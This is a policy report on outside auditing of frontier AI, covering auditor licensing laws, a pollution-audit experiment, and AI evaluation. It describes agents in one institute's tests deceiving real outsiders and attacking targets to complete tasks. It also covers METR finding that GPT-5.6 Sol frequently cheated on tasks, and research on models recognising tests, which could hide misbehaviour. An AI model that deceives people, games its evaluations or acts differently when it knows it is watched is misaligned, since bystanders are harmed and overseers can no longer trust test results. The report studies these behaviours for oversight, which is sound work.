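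Seventeen of the actions came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. These rates are not good estimates of how often each model misbehaves. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. The institute had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, though agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

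The institute also could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and when they thought it was an exercise. The same difficulty affected METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a tester owes to outsiders

Unlike developers, who agree to a test and can protect themselves by contract, the maintainer did not know that a test was going on, gained nothing from it, and had to spend time fending off fictitious people. A duty of care towards such bystanders usually covers the harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, so the institute's responsibility depends largely on what it should have expected.

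The institute says that the behaviour went beyond what it had anticipated. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The programmer Simon Willison, however, finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters began to attack real targets. In the institute's defence, its earlier tests had shown what models could do when told to attack, and nobody had told these agents to deceive anyone. But by May it knew better than almost anyone how capable such models were, and it had never told the agents to leave the outside world alone. It could have limited where the agents could go without predicting the particular deception.

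Other testers made similar mistakes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed such incidents on the same day as the institute.

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a framework by Hurel and colleagues on what could go wrong when a developer gives an outside tester access. It rates each danger as low, medium or high and proposes controls. For example, it treats permission to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and it recommends that testers' passwords expire automatically. The framework draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

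Nearly all of this protects the developer. The main dangers listed are theft of the model, tampering with it and leaks of information about it. The framework formally covers only private testers and independent researchers, so it does not apply to a government institute. It also leaves out misbehaviour by the model itself, to concentrate on what people do. As a result, its treatment of internet access is odd. It includes the risk that an outsider might use the connection to manipulate the model or to keep a way in, but marks the use of the model to cause real-world harm as not applicable to that kind of access, although harm to outsiders was the danger that mattered two months later.

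Some of the framework's principles would still work if they were used to protect bystanders instead. "Least privilege" means giving someone only the access the job requires. The agents needed to download tools, and a short list of approved sites might have allowed that. "Assume breach" means planning for the defences to fail, and here the defence was the model's own good conduct. The framework also calls for prompt notice of incidents, but only between testers and developers.

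The institute has since adopted much of this itself. It says that staff must now justify internet access each time, that it is building monitoring to block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and that it will check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. It told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties. The institute met its obligations to these people well after the incident, but it fell short on what it owed them beforehand.

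Tighter controls can make a test miss faults. A test without internet access would never have revealed that Mythos 5 might deceive a stranger to finish a task. In the formula for a clean report, closing off the internet can lower *s*, the share of faults that the test catches. A convincing imitation of the internet, with invented maintainers, would avoid most of the harm and keep much of the realism, though a capable model may notice the imitation. If the test needs the real internet, the tester should at least watch the run live. Everyone benefits from the knowledge, and it is hard to see why a few volunteers should bear the risk without knowing it.

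The institute investigated its own failure, so the investigation was not independent. In August it said it planned to have METR carry out an outside review, and the two were still deciding the scope.

### Access by goodwill

The institute's reliance on voluntary access became a practical problem in September 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days. That is longer than the institute's light round of tests, so a similar delay could take up the whole period before a release. Only legislation could give the institute a right to the models.

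The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has also tested models before release under voluntary agreements. In 2025 the US government refocused it on national security, and its tasks now include looking for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries. By November 2026 it had apparently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name the Associated Press uses. It has about an eighth of the British institute's funding, but the leading developers are American companies, and a request from the White House was enough to put British testers at the back of the queue. A government tester's access seems to depend more on where the developers are than on how good its tests are.

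Political direction can also affect what a government institute tests. The American body's brief includes rivals' models, and readers should allow for that when it reports on a Chinese one. The British institute has replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The prime minister received its December findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before publication, and the public learned of them the day after he called for limits on AI. It is proper for a government body to brief the government, and doing so doesn't change whether the model solved the test, but the choice of what to test and when to announce the results can still serve a policy.

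The UK government also has an economic interest in AI testing. It has estimated that the domestic industry for checking AI could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They want the institute to help build that industry, for instance by setting requirements against which the national accreditation body could certify testing firms. Certification would cover a firm's fitness to test, not the safety of any model. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models are within its remit. Close relations help a tester that depends on goodwill, but they also give it a reason to avoid disputes with developers.

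Secrecy is harder for an outsider to allow for. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Publishing the details immediately would help attackers, but while they stay secret the public cannot check whether the developers fixed the vulnerabilities. A government can also withhold a finding for national security reasons it does not explain. So a state tester may have a higher *q*, the chance that a bad finding never appears, even though no developer pays it. The tester could reduce this doubt by announcing its tests in advance.

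### What the institutes agree on

The British and American bodies have belonged to an international network since November 2024, together with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or AAIMES.

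The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises eight points of agreement that the members set out after a meeting in San Diego in 2025. Evaluators should decide the purpose of a test before designing it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. Depending on the purpose, the test should measure either the model's best performance or its likely performance in use. Evaluators should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and state the uncertainty. They should report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also consider whether a model behaves differently in other languages and cultures.

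The Mythos Preview reports meet most of these standards. They give the number of attempts and the computing budget, and they explain plainly why the simulated network was easier than a real one. They are weakest on repeatability, because an outsider would need the same version of the model with its filters off. The July runs did worse on quality checks because some tasks misled the agents about whether an honest solution existed.

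Members had not agreed on how far a test should be based on a risk model, what evaluators with limited time should do first, or how much of a dangerous result to publish. They were also unsure how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and connections, instead of the model alone. None of the eight points concerns keeping an agent contained or protecting people outside the test. The members wrote them before the July incident, when fewer testers had reason to worry about either. The UK coordinates the network in 2026 and has promised to lead work on more detailed guidance, which could include rules for any test that involves the live internet.

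## Licensing and assigning auditors by law

The UK institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. A legislature can make an audit compulsory and decide who may carry it out. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditors, and members of Congress proposed a federal one.

California's governor signed two bills on 9 September. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors whom the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a similar audit and add a federal licence for those who verify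 the very largest developers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already had rules for outside evaluators.

| Rule | Who may verify | Who chooses and pays | What they check | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Auditors designated as IVOs | The client, who may be the assessed company | Risks of an AI system | The client | Nothing automatic |
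| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | The client | Controls needed to comply with state law | The audited company | Nothing automatic |
| Illinois SB 315 | Any competent third party | The developer | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | Public and officials, with redactions | Possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Any competent third party | The developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Public and officials, with redactions | Possible fines of up to $1 million a day |
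| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | Federally licensed IVOs | The developer chooses; regulations would govern funding | Whether safeguards are adequate | Federal government in full, public with redactions | The developer must respond; possible emergency order |
| EU code | Qualified independent evaluators | The developer appoints | Systemic risks of a model | EU's AI Office, sometimes a public summary | The developer must weigh it; the AI Office can act |

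### California's title and its register

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming one. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report to the state on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it need not report its findings. A developer could therefore commission an assessment, dislike the result and never publish it. Designation may improve *s* (sensitivity) in the formula for a clean report, but it doesn't affect *q* (suppression).

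Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. The law firm Pillsbury describes one in which private bodies would certify AI models, giving the developers a defence against some civil claims. A later version, according to the California Assembly, would have created a state commission to set minimum standards for compliance and more advanced standards for safety. The final law includes neither the commission nor the defence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

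California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verifiers, as the bill's source. According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, Fathom and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, call it the first state framework of its kind. The claim may be true, but both have an interest in presenting a voluntary scheme as a landmark. Senator McNerney's office says the scheme starts on 1 January.

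AB 1405 is stricter, though mainly towards auditors. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor may not audit its own work or assign anyone who was materially involved in the audit's subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. Its report must disclose any important gaps in its access. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

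However, an auditor does not have to pass an examination to register. It supplies its contact details, its accreditations, a short description of its services and a procedure for its audits. It must show its registration number in its advertisements, but the statement that registration is not an endorsement appears on the state's website, where customers may never see it.

An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company as soon as the work ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead, which makes it easy for the large accounting firms to enter the market.

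### The compulsory audit in Illinois

The Illinois act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. Each year an outside auditor checks whether the developers have complied with the act's requirements, including that framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

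The auditor needs proven competence and access to people who understand the safety of frontier models, but does not need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, as long as the payment does not depend on the result, and the developer decides whether to hire the same auditor the next year.

This audit checks whether a developer kept promises that it wrote for itself. If the developer promises in its framework to look for signs that a model deceives its overseers, it complies by looking, even if it misses deception that occurred. The easiest way to do well is therefore to promise less. The act lists ten subjects that the framework has to cover, but the developer has a good deal of freedom over what to say about them.

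The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of public documents. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid note-taking. These precautions guard against theft but make it harder for an auditor to show later how it reached its conclusion.

The developer must publish the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can redact the report but must describe and justify the redactions. The Illinois General Assembly gave the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency a right to the redacted report, but no right to demand the full one. Officials may therefore have to decide whether to sue using only the information available to the public.

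Only the attorney general can seek a fine. The first fine can be at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company the act covers. Publicity may matter more, since the act requires a developer to publish an unfavourable report on its website.

### A licence from Washington

Representative Obernolte's office announced the federal bill on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before a House committee in September. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the revised proposal with reservations in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

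The bill's yearly audit closely follows the Illinois wording but would also give the auditor access to staff and systems. The bill's main addition is a further assessment for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. These developers would have to retain an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and has adequate methods. It would lose the licence if it stopped being independent or its methods became obsolete.

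A licensed IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough and whether the developer follows them. It would report at least every six months. The Under Secretary would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer couldn't bury or soften a finding before the government saw it. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

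Less urgent problems would have weaker consequences. The bill would fine a developer that failed to respond to a bad report, but its text doesn't clearly require the developer to fix the problem. Later regulations could add that requirement.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also give IVOs an awkward standard to apply, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO may be qualified to estimate the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but it is not especially qualified to decide how many medical discoveries would justify that chance. Collins and Evans would call this the political part of the decision. The bill would leave that part to a private firm selected by the developer, although the government would license the firm and approve its methods.

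### The European code and the White House accord

The EU's code for the most capable general-purpose models is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of these models to assess serious risks whether or not they sign it. The code is one way for them to show that they have complied with the Act. The European Commission can fine developers that breach the Act.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models and keep information secure. A signatory can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. If it found nobody, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory sends the evaluators'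 reports to the EU's AI Office with its own report, subject to confidentiality, and publishes a summary if that would help reduce the risk.

The search exception is understandable, because a rule nobody could meet would only delay releases. But the developer runs the search and judges who is suitable, so an outsider should ask how many evaluators applied and why the developer rejected them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much thinner. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. A company that chose a friendly auditor for a narrow task could plausibly claim to have kept its word. The accord's main value may be that six competitors have publicly accepted that an outsider should check them, which makes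 it harder for them to oppose a law on the same subject.

### What different audits allow an auditor to claim

A report by an "independent auditor" could rest on a week of reading or a year of continuous monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, introduces four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference.

At AAL-1, an auditor examines particular AI systems for a limited period with limited internal information. The auditor can report finding no serious conflict between the developer's claims and that evidence, but much of the conclusion depends on the developer's honesty. AAL-1 roughly matches the best current practice. AAL-2 requires deeper access to non-public information and to the organisation itself, so the auditor can check the company's claims against other evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as a starting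 point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

AAL-3 would support a stronger claim, with more evidence and less reliance on the company's word. At AAL-4, verification would be continuous and would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Governments could then rely on it to check that other governments were keeping an international agreement.

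The Illinois audit would probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, depending on whether developers let the auditor speak to staff. The licensed assessment in the FRONTIER Act is meant to reach a higher level through ongoing access to people and systems. Its lead assessor would have to certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material. An assessor can vouch for its own honesty and care, but it would need evidence at the top of the scale to be sure the developer hid nothing important, and Brundage and colleagues did not think that was feasible yet. Stating the assurance level on the report's cover would be more honest than certifying that nothing material is missing.

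### Who should pay the auditor

All these arrangements either let the developer choose its own auditor or leave room for it to do so. The best evidence that this matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), which reports an experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required certain plants to hire and pay an environmental auditor every year. For two years, researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff re-checked a random sample of the auditor's readings. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the readings were.

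Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the re-checks showed that about 59% did. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants polluted less.

These figures show how little a clean report can mean. Out of 100 plants under the old rules, 59 exceeded the limit and auditors reported 7. If those 7 reports were correct, the other 93 plants passed, including 52 that should have failed. A clean report then lowered the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%. Cutting the false passes by 80% would leave about 10 of them among 51 clean reports, so the chance would fall to about 20%. (This is a rough calculation, because the 80% covers several pollutants and the plants' behaviour changed too.)

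### From hundreds of factories to a few developers

The experiment changed assignment, payment and re-checks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The lesson that carries over best is that an auditor should not depend on the audited company for its next job. Choosing at random between even two auditors would stop a developer from rewarding leniency, so this doesn't require hundreds of companies.

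A simple model shows what a developer can gain by choosing. Suppose that each of *n* auditors would independently catch a given fault with probability 0.7, and that the developer can guess which ones would miss it. If the developer chooses, the fault comes to light only if every auditor would have caught it:

$$P(\text{caught}) = 0.7^{\,n}$$

This is 49% with two auditors and 24% with four. With random assignment it stays at 70%, however many auditors there are. Developers can't predict auditors this well in practice, but the direction of the effect matters. Licensing more auditors relieves a shortage, but it also gives a developer more chances to find a lenient one, unless somebody else chooses the auditor.

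Re-checks are harder to apply to AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney and measure it again. No standard measurement exists for whether a model might deceive its developer, and the model may have changed since the audit. If a regulator re-checked one in five annual reports, a developer's auditor could expect a re-check only once in five years. But a report may contain dozens of separate findings. If a second team re-checked a random fifth of them, an auditor that had falsified 10 findings would have about an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The developer would have to preserve the transcripts and the exact model version for the second team to use. California's registered auditors will have to keep the documents behind their results for ten years, which is a useful start.

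Rotating auditors also has greater drawbacks in AI. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and still changed its mind several times about what might slow the company's progress. If the auditor changed every year, each new one would spend much of the audit learning how the company works, and would carry one developer's secrets to the next. Assigning auditors at random for three years at a time, with strict confidentiality, would be a sensible compromise.

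Pooled funding would be the easiest part to adopt. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its act, and a similar levy could pay for auditors if the legislature amended the law. Pooled funding would also suit the embedded evaluators, whose payment now varies by company. But whoever controlled the pool would gain power over the auditors. A government that wanted favourable audits of its national champions could cut the auditors' fees or change the list of eligible firms. Fixing the fees by law would help with the first risk, and a public list and a public draw would limit the second.

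When auditors became more honest, the plants in Gujarat behaved better partly because the regulator could punish them severely. Honest audits would have less effect on developers that face only a small fine.

### The case against licensing

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, telling legislators that a register without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal. The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but she was largely right about the standards. The law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. But nobody has rules on what counts as a deceptive model that compare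 with accountants' agreed rules on what counts as revenue.

The delay until 2029 gives standards time to develop, but it also gives the industry time to influence them. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Leaving the engineers out would probably produce worse standards, because they know most about how the models work. Publishing each participant's employer and proposals would at least let outsiders see whose suggestions the state adopted. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. These reports would be a useful check, though they would reveal capture only after it had begun.

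Critics also fear that licensed auditors will approve models without checking them properly. A licence could persuade customers to stop asking questions, and a firm that has paid for one needs clients, which gives it a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept work in which one missed fault could bankrupt them. But the bill would remove most of the legal threat that discourages carelessness, and rely instead on the threat of losing the licence.

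An independent verification organisation (IVO) would lose its licence if the safeguards on a model it had verified proved inadequate, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. To protect its licence, a cautious IVO might list every weakness it could imagine. Its reports would then be strict but not very informative, and a developer could dismiss a serious warning as one of fifty routine ones. Requiring IVOs to rank their findings and state their confidence in each would make serious warnings harder to dismiss.

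The shortage of auditors is the most immediate difficulty. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the field has about a year and a half to build the expertise Illinois will require. The usual reply is that compulsory audits create steady demand, so firms will train people to meet it. The FRONTIER Act would also let IVOs subcontract specialist tasks, so a small biosecurity group could contribute without running a whole assessment.

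However, the bill would require existing developers to hire an IVO only within a year after the government first licensed one with the capacity to take the work. If the government licensed none, that duty would never begin, so an administration that disliked the law could delay the assessments for years without repealing it.

### Testing without the developer's permission

Some of the most independent testers have no contract with the developer. They buy ordinary accounts and try to make the model misbehave. They have no access to internal records, but nobody can narrow their scope or threaten to withhold the next assignment. The developer can still close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service, because a good test often involves asking the model for what the terms forbid.

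*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. (Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Developers would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, since a researcher without an account can't continue testing even if no one sues. To prevent developers from protecting only friendly researchers, the paper suggests letting universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal.

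The obvious objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. A developer that sees someone request instructions for a weapon can't tell why they want them. Having a university approve researchers in advance helps, but it excludes amateurs, who have found many faults in ordinary software. A developer could instead judge amateurs' conduct afterwards and restore a suspended account if the person had reported the fault promptly and harmed nobody.

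Signatories to the EU's code promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms protect freedom to report better than most contracts that embedded evaluators have signed, although the independent evaluators see less than embedded ones do.

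The American measures contain no equivalent promise. Illinois protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a concern to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so an employee who told METR about the same concern would have to rely on other laws for protection.

California's register may create new uncertainty for independent testers. AB 1405 specifies what a covered audit assesses, but not what makes an assessment an audit. Someone who tests a public chatbot is almost certainly outside the law. A non-profit that checks whether a developer follows its published safety framework might have to register, because state law requires large developers to follow those frameworks. The state can adopt regulations under the law, and could settle the question before the ban begins in 2029 by explicitly exempting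 unpaid public-interest research.

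## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that cheated

The laws on AI auditors cover who may test a model and who pays, and they assume that a competent auditor has a test that works. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release and could not say how capable the model was, because the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

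### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. Models tend to do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a curve of success rate against task length. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually work several times faster.

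The curve uses the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from 10 hours to 20. If *t* is the time a person needs and *H* is the horizon, the model's chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half. METR looks for the values of *H* and *β* that best fit the results.

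The method is weakest for the longest tasks, and METR treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. A few tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks in the original set but got a horizon of 59 minutes, because it solved none of the two- to four-hour tasks.

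### Three answers from the same transcripts

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR usually marks such runs as failures, but this time it also calculated the horizon with them left out and with them marked as successes.

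The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks once each, and each task takes a person twice as long as the one before.

| Minutes a person needs | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | solved | solved | solved | solved | failed | solved | cheated | solved | cheated | failed |

The middle column of the next table gives the horizons from fitting the curve to these ten results, and the last column gives METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

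| Cheating counts as | Horizon, ten invented tasks | Horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1.6 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Nothing (runs dropped) | 4 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Success | 20 hours | over 270 hours |

In the invented example, the share of tasks solved is 60%, 75% or 80%, depending on how the cheated runs are treated, but the horizon grows about thirteenfold. The two cheated runs were on long tasks, where few other results constrain the curve, and the logarithmic scale turns a modest shift in the curve into many hours. The 20-hour figure is longer than the longest task in the set (17 hours), and METR's figure of 270 hours is at least nine times as long as its own longest task. Dropping the cheated runs left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks. That explains the implausibly high upper limit of 11,400 hours,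 about five and a half years of full-time work.

The treatments also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure gives a horizon that describes how well the model does the assigned task, while counting it as success gives one that describes how well the model can obtain a pass mark, which is some evidence of skill but not of the skill the task was meant to test. Dropping the runs with cheating is fair only if the model cheats at random. If it cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve, dropping those runs removes its failures and keeps its successes.

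Even the lowest figure is not a safe minimum, because reviewers may have missed some cheating, which would make it too high. It may also be too low, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

### Whether METR was right not to choose

METR said it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Publishing all three was more useful than publishing 11.3 hours alone. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, so on its own it would have looked like an ordinary result for a new model. Readers of the full post learn why the test did not produce a reliable measurement.

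A refusal to give a number helps readers only if they know about it. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it trusts. On its tracker, METR lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without one, and cites limited capacity as a general reason for gaps. Readers cannot tell from this whether METR lacked the capacity to measure those models or measured them and did not trust the result.

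METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and that it would not allow fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but a trend is poor evidence that a particular model follows it, and the scores came from the company whose model was being tested.

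A non-disclosure agreement also required OpenAI to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusion or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

For a customer who wants to know whether a model tampers with tests, the cheating is a more useful finding than any of the horizons. But in its summary, METR says only that the cheating rate was the highest it had detected, and warns that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

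METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since a company that notices and reports overt faults would probably notice worse ones too. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR would then need evidence from inside the company to tell whether a drop in detected cheating meant that the model cheated less or hid it better.

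### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

A low rate of misbehaviour may mislead mainly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure this is to count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, usually by having another AI model read the transcripts. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that the share of transcripts with such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% in tests of conduct during part of the training of OpenAI's o3. In a later analysis of the same training, OpenAI noted that this phase had rewarded ability and included no tests of conduct. In tests of ability, the share of transcripts in which the model said it was in a test of conduct stayed at zero.

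Such counts miss anything the model recognises but doesn't write down. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gave the model a reason to falsify records, misconduct fell from 95.2% of runs before safety training to 0.7% in the released model. Reasoning about graders or oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had merely stopped writing such thoughts down. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forkast, it mentioned a test of its conduct in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5.

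A tester can also show a model conversations and ask which are tests. The UK AI Security Institute used both methods on three Anthropic models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the results.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
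| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests when asked, although it would seem the least aware from the first row alone.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, measures how well 12 models can tell test transcripts from real ones, using 746 transcripts. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

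These scores depend on how the tester asks. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind conversations from two sets of tests, it labelled at most 5% of them as tests, but it labelled more than 89% as tests when they asked where the same conversations came from. They regard an answer to a direct question as an upper limit on what a model would notice unasked, but this assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

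### How recognition weakens a clean result

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises a share *a* of all tests, the chance that 1,000 tests reveal no misbehaviour at all is

$$\left(1 - 0.01\,(1-a)\right)^{1000}$$

This is almost zero if the model recognises no tests, 14% if it recognises 80% of them, and 82% if it recognises 98%. In the formula for a clean report, recognition lowers *s*, the share of faults that a test catches. If the model recognises every test, adding more will not help.

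The AI Security Institute's figures for Opus 4.6 suggest a milder problem. If the model recognised between 2.3% and 45.5% of the tests, any upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour calculated from those tests should be multiplied by at most about 1.8. This correction assumes that the model recognises every kind of test equally often, but tests for the most serious misconduct usually need an unlikely story, such as an employee the model could blackmail, and are probably the easiest to recognise.

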